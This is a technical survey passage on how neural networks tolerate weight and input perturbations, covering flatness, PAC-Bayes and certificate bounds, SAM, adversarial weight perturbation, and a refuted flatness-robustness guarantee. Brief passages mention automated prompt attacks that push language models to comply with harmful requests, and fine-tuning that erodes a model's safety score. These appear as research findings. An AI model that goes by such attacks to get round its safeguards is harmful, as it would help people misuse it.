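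That recipe fails when later weights are negative. In the three-unit example, change the second of the two later weights to −1 and let ε = 0.1. The recipe gives a signal of 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.22. Lowering the second unit's incoming weight to 0.9, instead of raising it, gives 1.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.40. If two class scores multiply this signal by 1 and 0, the gap between them can grow by 0.48, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.464, even with the correct row sums.

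A simple repair is to add ε to the absolute value of every weight when calculating the sums. The limit for this network then becomes 0.904, which is valid but nearly twice the increase found above. The flaw affects the guarantee more than the experiments, because Tsai and colleagues use the formula as a penalty during training and then measure accuracy directly.

### Why the bound is loose for deep networks

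Adding ten layers with row sums of 2 would multiply the limit of 0.12 by 1,024, to about 123. For a margin of 1, the guarantee would then cover weight changes of up to 0.00008 instead of 0.08.

The bound grows this fast because it assumes that every error has the most harmful sign at every unit. Row sums can also be much larger than 2. A unit with 1,000 inputs and weights of size 0.03 has a row sum of 30, so the bound multiplies the error by 30. If the incoming errors had independent random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the typical error would stay about the same size. Tsai and colleagues point out that some networks reach the bound for a single layer, for instance when the signs and row sums line up. A deep trained network is unlikely to come close to it. The PAC-Bayes margin bounds have a similar weakness because they multiply spectral norms across layers.

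### Generalisation under the worst weight change

Tsai and colleagues also bound the *robust error*, which here means the share of new examples that a network would misclassify under some permitted change to one layer. Their proof uses *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well the networks in a given class can match random labels of +1 and −1 on the training inputs. A class that matches random labels well can fit noise, so it gets a larger penalty. Leaving out constant factors, the bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

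robust error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + Ψ, plus (A + B)/γ, plus √(ln(1/δ)/n)

Here γ is a chosen safety margin, n is the number of training examples, and Ψ bounds how far the weight change can move the margin. A, the penalty for ordinary networks, contains a product of spectral norms. B, the extra penalty for weight changes, contains a product of row and column sums.

If all inputs have the same summed size, B is about Ψ/√n. With Ψ = 0.12 and 50,000 examples, B is only about 0.0005. Requiring robustness mainly increases the first term, because a training example now counts as a success only if its margin exceeds γ + Ψ. If Ψ is 123, hardly any examples will meet that condition.

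Tsai and colleagues call their bound "non-vacuous", but they don't mean that it is below 1. They measured the product of spectral norms, the main ingredient of A, on training sets of increasing size. The product grew with ordinary training, as Nagarajan and Kolter had found, but with Tsai and colleagues' training method it shrank along with the test error. This partly answers the objection that such bounds grow as data are added, even though the test error falls.

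The bound is still far too large to be informative. The spectral norms also limit how large a margin can be, so we can work out the smallest possible value of A/γ. For a four-layer network and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, it is above 100 when the images have similar lengths, even if every margin is as large as the norms permit.

### A training loss with three parts

The two bounds suggest a way to train networks that tolerate weight changes. Tsai and colleagues minimise

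classification loss + λ × (largest possible change in margin) + μ × (row and column sums)

λ and μ set the strength of two penalties. The λ term penalises the limit on how much the margin can change when the weights in every layer change. The μ term penalises the total of every layer's largest row sum and largest column sum, because products of these sums appear in the generalisation bound. Since the limit comes from a formula, training doesn't need to search for harmful weights, and a pass through the data took 6.7 seconds instead of 5.1.

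They tested the method on a small MNIST network with four layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units. To measure the network's tolerance to weight changes, they attacked the weights in 200 steps. Each step shifted every weight a little in the direction that raised the loss, then pulled back any weight that had moved more than ε from its trained value. The table gives test accuracy after the attack.

| Largest change per weight | Ordinary training | Three-part loss | Training on weight attacks |
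|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.3% | 80.3% | 10% |
| 0.005 | 19.0% | 50.2% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 9.7% | 39.8% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 8.9% | 39.6% | 12% |

Over the full range of attack strengths, the best network's area under the accuracy curve was about twice the ordinary network's. The last column comes from networks trained on attacked weights. Since guessing gives 10%, those networks had evidently learned almost nothing, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a well-tuned version of that method would perform. SAM, which also trains at harmful nearby weights, works well.

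The rescaling objection applies here too, since a network with larger weights looks more tolerant of a fixed ε. But larger weights can't easily explain the gains, because the three-part loss penalises them and produced weights that cluster more tightly around zero.

Tsai and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and one setting of the new loss made it much more stable but lowered its ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 58.7% to 13.1% after an attack changed the weights by up to 0.001. With this setting of the new loss, it fell from 42.7% to 38.7%.

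### How reliable are these results?

The paper reports no error bars, but some of its tables give a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. In three experiments with 1,000 training images, Tsai and colleagues compared their μ penalty with two standard penalties on the weights. When the penalty strength is zero, all three experiments should be identical, but the reported accuracies for attacks of 0.002 are 55.1%, 43.5% and 52.9%. Differences of several points could therefore be chance, although the 30-point gap in the table above is probably too large for that.

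The same tables weaken the claim that only the new penalty helps. For attacks of 0.001, the new penalty raised accuracy from 67.9% to at most 75.1%, while ordinary weight decay reached 74.7%. Weight decay also cut the generalisation gap from 5.9 to 0.9 points, but the gap widened again at higher strengths, whereas the new penalty reduced it more steadily.

Tsai and colleagues also rounded the trained weights to two bits, which leaves four possible values. Accuracy fell by 85.1 points for the ordinary MNIST network and by 28.7 points for the one trained with the new loss. Lower sensitivity may not be the only reason for the smaller drop. Rounded values are usually closer together when the weights span a narrower range, so the new network's rounding errors may also have been smaller.

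These tests all measure how well small networks tolerate changes to their weights. The paper's title includes the words "adversarial robustness", but none of the tests measures resistance to adversarial examples.

### Certificates and rounding

If an attack changes an answer, the network's true tolerance is smaller than the attack's ε, while if a bound rules out any change to the answer, the tolerance is at least the bound's ε. A bound that does this is called a *certificate*. In the worked example, the margin moves by at most 12ε, so a margin of 0.6 certifies the answer for any ε below 0.05.

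Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, developed an efficient way to compute such certificates and connected them to quantisation. Rounding weights to evenly spaced values moves each one by at most half the spacing, so if the spacing is just under 0.1, rounding can't change an answer certified for weight changes below 0.05. If the layer's weights lie between −0.75 and 0.75, about 16 values cover the range, so each weight can be stored in four bits.

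With the ten extra layers, the certified ε falls to about 0.00005, so the spacing would have to be about 0.0001, which takes 14 bits. Real networks often tolerate much coarser rounding than this simple kind of certificate would allow. The certificate also covers only one input and one rounded layer, but a useful guarantee must cover most inputs and every layer.

Weng and colleagues report that using their certificates to choose the rounding significantly improved the generalisation of quantised networks. Tsai and colleagues object that the certificates need an extra optimisation procedure and more computation, and that their complicated form makes generalisation hard to study. They prefer their own formula because it is simpler to analyse and to use in training.

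### Random and worst directions in language models

A certificate has to hold for the worst direction of weight change, which in language models is far more harmful than most directions. Chen and colleagues use the term *basin* for the region in which random weight changes leave a model's score largely intact.

Adding Gaussian noise to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B did not change its scores of 84% on mathematics and 76% on general knowledge until the noise had a standard deviation above 0.0015. Its coding score fell more gradually, from 88% without noise to 80% at 0.003 and 45% at 0.005, and reached zero at 0.006. Larger models in the same family had wider basins. The model with half a billion weights had no clear basin, while the basin of the 32-billion-weight model was nearly twice as wide as that of Qwen2.5-7B.

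Fine-tuning, which continues training on new data, moves the weights in a direction that is neither random nor the worst possible. Noise of 0.003 on each of seven billion weights moves them a total distance of about 251. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on a general set of instructions moved its weights by only 3.1, and the developer's own version for long documents is 152 from the original. But direction also matters. When Chen and colleagues moved the weights further in the direction of ten training steps on harmful requests, the safety score collapsed quickly, while the scores for knowledge, mathematics and coding held up.

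They also derive a guarantee that covers every direction. It concerns a score between 0 and 1, averaged over copies of the model with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each weight. Moving the weights by a distance d, in any direction, changes this average by at most

d / (σ√(2π))

When two networks' original weights are close together, their noisy copies overlap almost completely, so both averages cover nearly the same networks. The bound contains no product over layers, so it doesn't loosen with depth as Tsai and colleagues' bound does.

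But the guarantee covers only tiny distances. For σ = 0.003, it allows the score to change by 1, its whole range, at a distance of 0.0075. A sharper version of the theorem starts from an average score of 0.9 and guarantees at least 0.61 at a distance of 0.003. Chen and colleagues put the edge of the guaranteed region at 0.01, about 25,000 times shorter than the length of the noise. Every fine-tuned model they measured was further away than that. The noise is long because it adds a little to each of seven billion weights, while the worst change can put its whole length into a single harmful direction. Like PAC-Bayes bounds, the guarantee applies to the noisy copies, not to the original model.

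Tolerance of random noise may still be useful in practice. Chen and colleagues trained two language models with 127 million weights each, one in the usual way and one with noise added to its weights, then fine-tuned both on instructions. Loss on the kind of web text they were first trained on rose from 2.94 to 3.49 for the ordinary model, and from 2.97 to 3.37 for the model trained with noise. The model trained with noise therefore forgot less, although both models are very small by current standards.

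### Training for noisy hardware

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* compares two ways to prepare a network for the noise of analog chips: adding random noise to the weights during training, and SAM. The added noise is scaled to the largest weight in each filter (the group of weights that produces one of a layer's outputs), so a network can't reduce its effect by making all its weights larger. The table gives the test accuracy of ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, averaged over three trained networks and ten noise samples for each.

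| Training method | No test noise | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3% | 77.2% | 72.0% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| Random noise, 0.02 | 78.9% | 77.6% | 75.8% | 67.1% | 50.1% |
| Random noise, 0.05 | 78.7% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| Random noise, 0.08 | 77.1% | 76.2% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 80.3% | 79.1% | 76.8% | 66.5% | 52.9% |
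| SAM, ρ = 0.8 | 72.3% | 71.0% | 67.0% | 50.9% | 19.0% |

SAM did best under light noise, and training with random noise did best under heavy noise. At every test noise level, the best noise-trained network had been trained with more noise than it was tested with. Its advantage over a network trained at the test level was negligible at a noise level of 0.02 and two percentage points at 0.07. The trade-off between training loss and penalty in PAC-Bayes bounds may explain this.

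When noise was added to the weights, low loss on the training data was a poor guide to accuracy on the test data. On TinyImageNet, with noise of 0.05 on the weights, a network trained with noise of 0.04 classified 82.0% of training images and 48.8% of test images correctly. A network trained with noise of 0.08 classified fewer training images correctly (68.5%) but more test images (54.3%).

Flatness on the training data did not predict accuracy under noise either. In plots of the CIFAR-100 loss, the network trained with noise of 0.05 was flatter on the training data than any of the SAM networks shown, but two of those SAM networks were flatter on the test data. Late in training, sharpness on the test data often rose while sharpness on the training data fell. Among networks trained with random noise, however, more noise gave flatter plots on both the training and test data. Flatness therefore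 seems to be a better guide when comparing networks trained with the same method than networks trained with different methods.

Strong perturbations can also stop a network from learning. SAM with ρ = 0.8 was worse than ordinary training at every noise level. The team traced this to very small gradients early in training, because SAM quickly moves the weights into flat regions where the loss is still high. Increasing the perturbation gradually from zero raised the best accuracy under noise of 0.07 from 53.6% to 60.2% for SAM and from 61.4% to 65.3% for random noise.

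The same pattern appeared in simulations of two kinds of analog memory. On flash memory, which had small errors, the best SAM network reached 80.8% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for ordinary training and 79.0% for the best noise-trained network. On resistive memory, whose errors were about ten times as large, the best noise-trained network reached 74.3%, compared with 68.4% for the best SAM network and 65.6% for ordinary training. These accuracies are probably somewhat optimistic, since the team chose when to stop training based on accuracy on the noisy test data.

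## Does tolerance of weight changes imply tolerance of input changes?

Changing a network's first-layer weights can have the same effect as changing its input, so a network that tolerates weight changes might also resist adversarial examples. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) compares weight and input changes within one layer and assumes that robustness to one may carry over to the other. Whether it carries over depends on the loss function and on how flatness is measured.

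### Turning an input change into a weight change

Let W₁ be the first layer's weight matrix. Changing the input from x to x + δ changes the result of the multiplication from W₁x to W₁x + W₁δ. Leaving the input alone and adding

U = W₁δxᵀ/‖x‖²

to the weights does the same, because xᵀx equals ‖x‖² and cancels the denominator, so that (W₁ + U)x = W₁x + W₁δ. Every later layer receives the same signals in both cases, so the output and the loss are also the same.

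Many other weight changes match the same input change, but Feng, Zhang and Tu (2022) show in *Activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks reveals two co-determinants for generalization* that this one is the smallest. Its length is ‖W₁δ‖/‖x‖, which is at most ‖W₁‖·‖δ‖/‖x‖. A small input change therefore corresponds to a small weight change, unless the weights are large or the input is close to zero.

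For example, a unit with weights (2, −1) outputs 1 for the input (1, 1). Changing the input by (0.1, −0.1) raises the output to 1.3. Adding 0.15 to both weights, with the original input, also gives 1.3.

If no first-layer weight change up to a certain length raises the loss on one example much, then no input change of the corresponding size does either. This holds exactly for any network whose first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix.

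### One weight change for each input

Which weight change has the same effect as a given input change depends on the input. For the input (1, −1), the same unit outputs 3, and changing that input by (0.1, −0.1) again raises the output by 0.3. But adding 0.15 to both weights has no effect on the output for this input, because the two contributions cancel.

An attacker changes each image separately, which corresponds to a different weight change for each image. Worst-case sharpness usually applies one weight change to all the examples and measures the average loss, so a rise of 5 in the loss on one of 50,000 training images adds only 0.0001.

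Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting*, note that giving each example its own worst weight change yields a sharpness at least as large as using one worst change for all the examples. In the two-weight network with targets of 0.8 and 1.2, sharpness was 0.038 with separate changes and 0.011 with a shared one. Researchers usually measure sharpness with a shared change because separate changes require a separately perturbed copy of the network for every example. A network can therefore look flat on average while its loss on single examples is sensitive to both weight and input changes.

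Tolerance of input changes doesn't imply tolerance of weight changes either. *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) compares three networks of different sizes that have the same decision boundary and respond identically to input changes. The larger networks tolerated worst-case weight changes better.

### When flatness does limit input sensitivity

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, consider a network that is trained with squared-error loss and fits every training example perfectly. The Hessian trace is then the average, over the training examples, of the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. Squared lengths are never negative, so the examples' contributions can't cancel, and a low trace means that the output is insensitive to small weight changes on most examples.

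The link between weights and inputs then gives

average of ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / smallest ‖x‖²) × tr(H)

where f is the network's output and ∇ₓf is its gradient with respect to the input. In networks trained on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, Ma and Ying found a strong correlation between the sizes of the weight gradients and the input gradients.

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, extend the bound to networks with several outputs, but point out that it doesn't explain this correlation. The factor in front of the trace varies so much between networks that the bound can rise while sharpness falls. For example, the two-weight network computes the same function at (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), so its squared input gradient is 1 at all three settings. But the bound is 2 at the first setting,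 10,001 at the second and 1.0001 at the third. If the bound uses only the first layer's curvature, it is exactly 1 at all three.

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown therefore bound the network's sensitivity to changes in the signals entering every layer, not only in the network's input. They report a consistent positive correlation between this sensitivity and sharpness, including in tests on 181 pretrained vision transformers.

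These results concern very small changes around training inputs and require squared-error loss. Most classifiers instead use cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the right class), which is nearly flat when the network is very confident and right.

### Flatness in the last layer

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, tried to derive a guarantee for cross-entropy loss. They split a classifier into a feature extractor, which turns an input x into a list of features φ, and a last layer with weights w, which turns the features into class scores. They measure curvature with a simplified form of relative flatness, called relative sharpness, that is never smaller than the original. For one example it equals

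κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ)

where ŷⱼ is the probability that the network gives to class j. The sum measures the network's uncertainty. With two classes, it is 0.5 when each has a probability of 50% and about 0.02 when one has 99%. The formula doesn't contain the correct label, so a confident mistake looks as flat as a confident right answer.

Walter and colleagues then go from weight curvature to input changes in four steps:

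1. Suppose the feature extractor can stretch an input change by a factor of at most L, and the features have length at least r. An input change of length δ then moves the features by at most Δ = Lδ/r, as a fraction of their length.
2. The moved features can be written as φ + ΔAφ, where A is a rotation or reflection. Since w(φ + ΔAφ) = (w + ΔwA)φ, moving the features has the same effect as adding ΔwA to the last layer's weights.
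3. Expanding the loss around w gives a gradient term proportional to Δ, a curvature term of at most ½Δ²κ, and a remainder proportional to Δ³.
4. At a minimum, they set the gradient term to zero.

With k classes and m features, the result is

rise in loss ≤ δ²L²κ/(2r²) + δ³kmL⁶/(24r³)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated rise, ε, gives a radius within which the loss should rise by no more than ε. Flatter networks get a larger radius, but only up to a point, because the remainder doesn't shrink with κ. With ten classes, 512 features, ε = 0.1, L = 10 and inputs scaled to length 1 or less, the radius is at most about 0.008, even if κ is zero. On the same scale, a standard attack on CIFAR-10, which changes each colour value by up to 8/255, can have a length of 0.031. Walter and colleagues say they don't intend the bound to be tight in practice.

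They conclude that flatness gives only local robustness. It limits how fast the loss rises near the examples where flatness is measured, but not further away.

### Confidently wrong in a flat region

The team also measured relative sharpness further away, along the path of an attack. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image a small step in a direction that raises the loss, while keeping the total change within a limit. They ran it for ten steps with a limit of 8/255 per colour value. They tested four convolutional networks (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11), each trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100.

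Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) first reported the pattern in *The Uncanny Valley*. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until around the third step of the attack and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising before levelling off. The formula for κ explains this. Sharpness peaks near the decision boundary, where the network is least certain. Once the label has flipped, further steps make the network more confident in the wrong class, so the loss around the image flattens. On CIFAR-100, the unaltered images lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attack still ended in flat ones.

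The 2024 paper also covers networks trained on adversarial examples. The turning point came later in networks trained more strongly to resist attack. Networks trained against changes of 6/255 or more stayed in sharp regions when attacked with changes of up to 12/255 over 20 steps, but they too reached flat regions when attacked with changes of up to 24/255 over 50 steps.

The pattern was weaker in three language models from 2023, each with about seven billion weights. The team attacked them with 100 harmful requests, using an automated method that changes the prompt to make the model comply. On average, Vicuna first became sharper and then moved slowly into flatter regions. Guanaco showed less of this, and Llama 2 stayed comparatively sharp. The team suspects that stronger attacks would also reach flat regions in these models. They measured only the last layer and justify this by showing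 that all of a ReLU network's curvature originates at its output. That argument doesn't cover language models, because attention layers can add curvature too.

In their 2026 paper, Walter and colleagues also changed sharpness without retraining, by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor s. A larger s makes the network more confident, which flattens the loss. They measured the scaled networks along the path of a weak attack that left the original ResNet-18 with 90.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10. As s increased, the loss stayed nearly constant for more of the path, then rose abruptly. Images with lower sharpness at the start generally had wider flat regions around them, although this correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100.

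The same scaling can make a vulnerable network look robust. Under the standard ten-step attack, the original ResNet-18 classified 0% of the altered images correctly, while the network with s = 100 reached 93%, the same as its accuracy on unaltered images. The attack failed on the scaled network because the gradients had become too small to follow, a problem called *gradient masking*. Every adversarial example found for the original network also fooled the scaled networks, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest. Scaling can therefore make the last layer much flatter without moving the decision boundary.

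### A guarantee that leaves out the gradient

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that the guarantee of local robustness also fails. The fourth step of the derivation is wrong because only the average gradient has to be zero at a minimum of the average loss, so the gradient term for a single example can be nonzero.

His counterexample has two classes, a single feature equal to the input, and three training examples, all with x = 1. Two are in class 1 and one is in class 0. The average loss is lowest when the network gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, for instance with weights of 0 for class 0 and ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for class 1. The slope of the loss there, with respect to the class-1 weight minus the class-0 weight, is −1/3 for each class-1 example and +2/3 for the class-0 example, so the slopes sum to zero.

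Now change the input of a class-1 example from 1 to 0.99. The calculation goes as follows:

- **Actual rise.** The loss goes from ln(1 + 2⁻¹) to ln(1 + 2^−0.99), a rise of 0.00232.
- **Certified rise.** κ is 0.480 × 1 × 0.444 = 0.214. With L = 1, r = 0.99, k = 2 and m = 1, the formula allows a rise of 0.000011.

The loss rises by more than 210 times the certified amount. For a tolerated rise of 0.0001, the formula certifies every change up to 0.0299, but this change of 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times that tolerance. This refutes the guarantee, which concerns the loss, though it isn't a successful attack because the network's answer doesn't change.

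The training examples in this case contradict one another, but with cross-entropy loss the problem remains even when a network fits its data well. As the probability of the right class, p, approaches 1, the gradient and the curvature both shrink in proportion to 1 − p, so the gradient term stays just as important relative to the curvature term. In Ma and Ying's setting, by contrast, a perfect fit makes the gradient of the squared-error loss exactly zero while the curvature remains.

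The remainder in the 2025 preprint of Walter and colleagues' paper is also flawed, because its formula leaves out ‖w‖. The weight change ΔwA has length Δ‖w‖, so the remainder should grow with the cube of ‖w‖. Suppose a two-class network has one feature, and long training has made the difference between its scores 100 times that feature. At a feature value of 0.5, the gradient and κ are both practically zero. Moving the feature to −0.5 changes the predicted class and raises the loss by 50, but the formula allows a rise of only 0.67. This is the abrupt rise in the scaling experiment, and restoring the gradient term wouldn't fix the formula.

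### Equal predictions, different sharpness

Opazo's other objection concerns the softmax symmetry. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes neither the predictions nor the original relative flatness, but the simplified version contains ‖w‖², which this can increase without limit. In the counterexample, adding 10 to both weights multiplies κ by about 446.

This makes the radius depend on an arbitrary choice, though the certificate is no less safe, because a larger κ gives a smaller radius. Opazo removes the dependence by subtracting the average of the class weight vectors from each of them, which gives the lowest κ of any equivalent network. Ordinary training doesn't inflate κ much. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, κ started 10–12% above this minimum and moved towards it during training. Setting one class's weights to zero, a standard convention in statistics, doubles κ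 on average.

The symmetry matters more when κ is part of the training loss. Han and colleagues added κ to the loss in their grokking experiments, which are the best evidence that flatness helps cause generalisation. Opazo took pairs of networks with identical predictions, shifted one so that its κ was 100 times as large, and gave both one training step with the same penalty. In all five pairs of CIFAR-10 ResNets trained end to end, some predicted probabilities then differed by at least 0.99. When the penalty used the centred measure instead, the predictions within each pair did not diverge.

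In Opazo's longer CIFAR-10 runs, training that pushed κ up reduced accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average. The networks recovered after he removed the penalty, but they didn't consistently show the delayed generalisation that defines grokking. Opazo concludes that his experiments don't settle whether relative flatness is necessary for generalisation. Han and colleagues' result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, because their penalty may have acted partly through the size of the weights.

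### The repaired bound

Opazo's replacement keeps the gradient term and uses a measure of the weights that the softmax symmetry doesn't affect. If the features move by d, then

rise in loss ≤ ‖d‖·‖g‖ + (D²/8)·‖d‖²

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between any two classes' weight vectors. The second term follows from a fact about cross-entropy loss. Its curvature along any direction equals the variance of the class weights along that direction, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. These values span a range of at most D, and the variance of any quantity is at most a quarter of its squared range. The curvature is therefore at most D²/4 everywhere, so the bound needs neither a minimum nor a remainder term.

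In the two-class example, g is 0.231 and D is 0.693, so the bound for a change of 0.01 is 0.002317, just above the actual rise of 0.002316. For a tolerated rise of 0.0001, the certified radius falls from 0.0299 to 0.00043.

Opazo tested both formulas on five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using the same 2,048 test images for each. He moved each image's features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The ratios below are medians.

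| Change, as a fraction of feature length | Cases where the rise exceeded the curvature term | Gradient term ÷ curvature term | Repaired bound ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38 |

The repaired bound held in every case, but it becomes loose as the change grows. For a tolerated rise of 0.1, a radius calculated from the curvature term alone was too large for 24% of the image–network pairs. Because these tests changed features rather than images, a guarantee for images also needs a reliable value for L, which is hard to compute for a deep network and often too large to be useful.

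### Which parts of the claim survive?

Walter and colleagues' guarantee that flatness implies local robustness doesn't hold as stated. Opazo gives a counterexample small enough to check by hand, and Walter and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The table shows that the omitted gradient term matters most for the smallest changes, where a local guarantee should be strongest. The repaired bound no longer includes the curvature measured at the example, leaving the gradient and the distances between the class weights.

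It is still plausible that low sharpness often goes with a loss that changes slowly around correctly classified examples, because the cross-entropy loss of a confident network has both a small gradient and low curvature. This is consistent with the wide flat regions in the scaling experiment. But the network with s = 100 shows that confidence does not indicate how far an example is from the decision boundary.

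The claim that flatness doesn't give global robustness still holds, because the measurements along the attack paths don't depend on the faulty bound. The link between input changes and weight changes is exact, and with squared-error loss and a perfect fit, it implies that flatness limits average input sensitivity. For ordinary classifiers, no one has yet proved that a flatter network is more robust to adversarial inputs.

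## Do flatter networks resist adversarial inputs in experiments?

Without a proof, the evidence has to come from trained networks. Most of it concerns *adversarial training*, the standard way to make a network resist attack. It looks for the weights w that minimise

the average over training examples of max L(w; x + δ), over all δ of size at most ε

This is a min-max problem, because the weights minimise a loss that the input change δ maximises. For CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255 per colour value. Each update first runs a PGD attack on every image in the batch, typically for ten steps, to approximate the maximum. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. SAM solves a similar problem, but maximises the loss over weight changes instead of input changes.

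In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, adversarial training took about ten times as much computation as ordinary training and lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 94.5% to 84.5%.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training also overfits if it runs for too long. After a certain point, the robust loss keeps falling on the training data but rises on the test data. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this problem, which researchers call *robust overfitting*, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020).

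In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. After 200 passes through the data, it correctly classified 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. In ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy is below ten points. Accuracy on attacked test images had peaked at pass 103, soon after the first cut in the learning rate.

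The simplest remedy is *early stopping*, which keeps the weights from the point in training when accuracy on attacked held-out images was highest. In one of Rice, Wong and Kolter's experiments, it reduced the error on attacked test images from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched the best methods of the time. More data also helps. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues found that when they used 20 million generated images, the network was best at the end of training, so stopping early gained little.

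### Flatness of which loss?

A network can be flat in its ordinary loss and sharp in its robust loss. For example, suppose a single unit without ReLU outputs v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ and has one training example, (1, 0), with a target of 1. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) both fit this example exactly. The ordinary loss around both is ½(v₁ − 1)², so they are equally flat for weight changes of a fixed size.

If an attacker can move the input by up to 0.1 in any direction, the robust loss is 0.005 at (1, 0) and 0.505 at (1, 10). Raising v₁ by 0.1 adds 0.005 to the ordinary loss at both points, but it adds 0.017 to the robust loss at (1, 0) and 0.107 at (1, 10).

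Measuring the flatness of the robust loss requires new adversarial examples after every weight perturbation, because the most harmful input change depends on the weights. Wu and colleagues point out that two earlier studies reused adversarial examples made for the unperturbed network. This underestimates the robust loss, and neither study found the expected link between flatness and robustness. Using new examples for each perturbation, Wu and colleagues saw the robust loss stay flat around the current weights until test robustness peaked, then sharpen as the gap between training and test robustness grew.

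### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues then trained for flatness directly. Their method, *adversarial weight perturbation* (AWP), applies the idea of SAM to the robust loss. One update goes as follows:

1. Attack each image in the batch with ten steps of PGD.
2. Move the weights one step in the direction that raises the average loss on the attacked images. Each layer moves by at most a fraction γ of its own length, usually 0.5% or 1%.
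3. Compute the gradient at the perturbed weights, using the same attacked images.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with that gradient.

Each image gets its own input change, but the whole batch shares one weight change. The PGD attack already takes up most of the training time, so the method adds only about 8% to it. Repeating steps 1 and 2 within an update brought little further benefit.

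The table gives results for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, using the best weights each method reached during training. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, alters the images by up to 8/255. One of the four doesn't need gradients. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training. TRADES penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its altered copy, and MART puts more emphasis on misclassified images.

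| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary accuracy with AWP | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.1% | 85.6% | 52.6% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 84.7% | 85.4% | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| MART | 84.2% | 84.4% | 51.1% | 54.2% |
| Pretraining on other images | 87.9% | 88.3% | 54.9% | 57.4% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 88.3% | 59.5% | 60.1% |

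The gains from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) range from 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points, but they look much larger at the end of training. For a ResNet-18 under a 20-step PGD attack, AWP raised the best accuracy from 52.8% to 55.4% and the final accuracy from 44.4% to 54.7%. Most of the final gain therefore comes from preventing robust overfitting.

Random weight perturbations didn't work as a substitute for worst-case ones. They flattened the robust loss only when they were at least 60% as long as each layer's weights, and perturbations that large stopped the network from learning well. Worst-case perturbations limited to 2% of the length of each layer's weights (γ = 2%) gave the flattest robust loss, but robustness fell on both the training and test data. Wu and colleagues conclude that flatness narrows the gap between training and test robustness, which helps only if training robustness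 is high.

"Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization" justifies AWP with a PAC-Bayes bound on the robust error, but the bound is of little use for real networks. If a network has 11 million weights and the norm of the random noise is 0.5% of the norm of the weights, the KL term is about 220 billion. With 50,000 training images, the penalty is then about 8,400, and since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is vacuous.

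### Flatness across many training methods

Stutz, Hein and Schiele made the broadest comparison in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the training data with many variants of adversarial training, without early stopping by default. They then tested the networks on 1,000 images with changes of up to 8/255. They used PGD to measure the robust loss and AutoAttack to measure the *robust error*, here the share of test images misclassified under attack.

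Average-case sharpness was the mean rise in robust loss over ten random weight changes, each moving every layer by up to half the length of its weight vector. Worst-case sharpness came from a search for the most harmful change that moved each layer by up to 0.075% of that length.

Robust loss correlated more strongly with average-case sharpness (0.85) than with worst-case sharpness (0.54). The largest Hessian eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness. Average-case sharpness measured on training images still predicted test robustness. The table shows some of the methods, and lower sharpness values mean flatter networks.

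| Method | Robust error, training | Robust error, test | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Robust error, test, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 10.7% | 62.8% | 1.21 | 6.48 | 54.6% |
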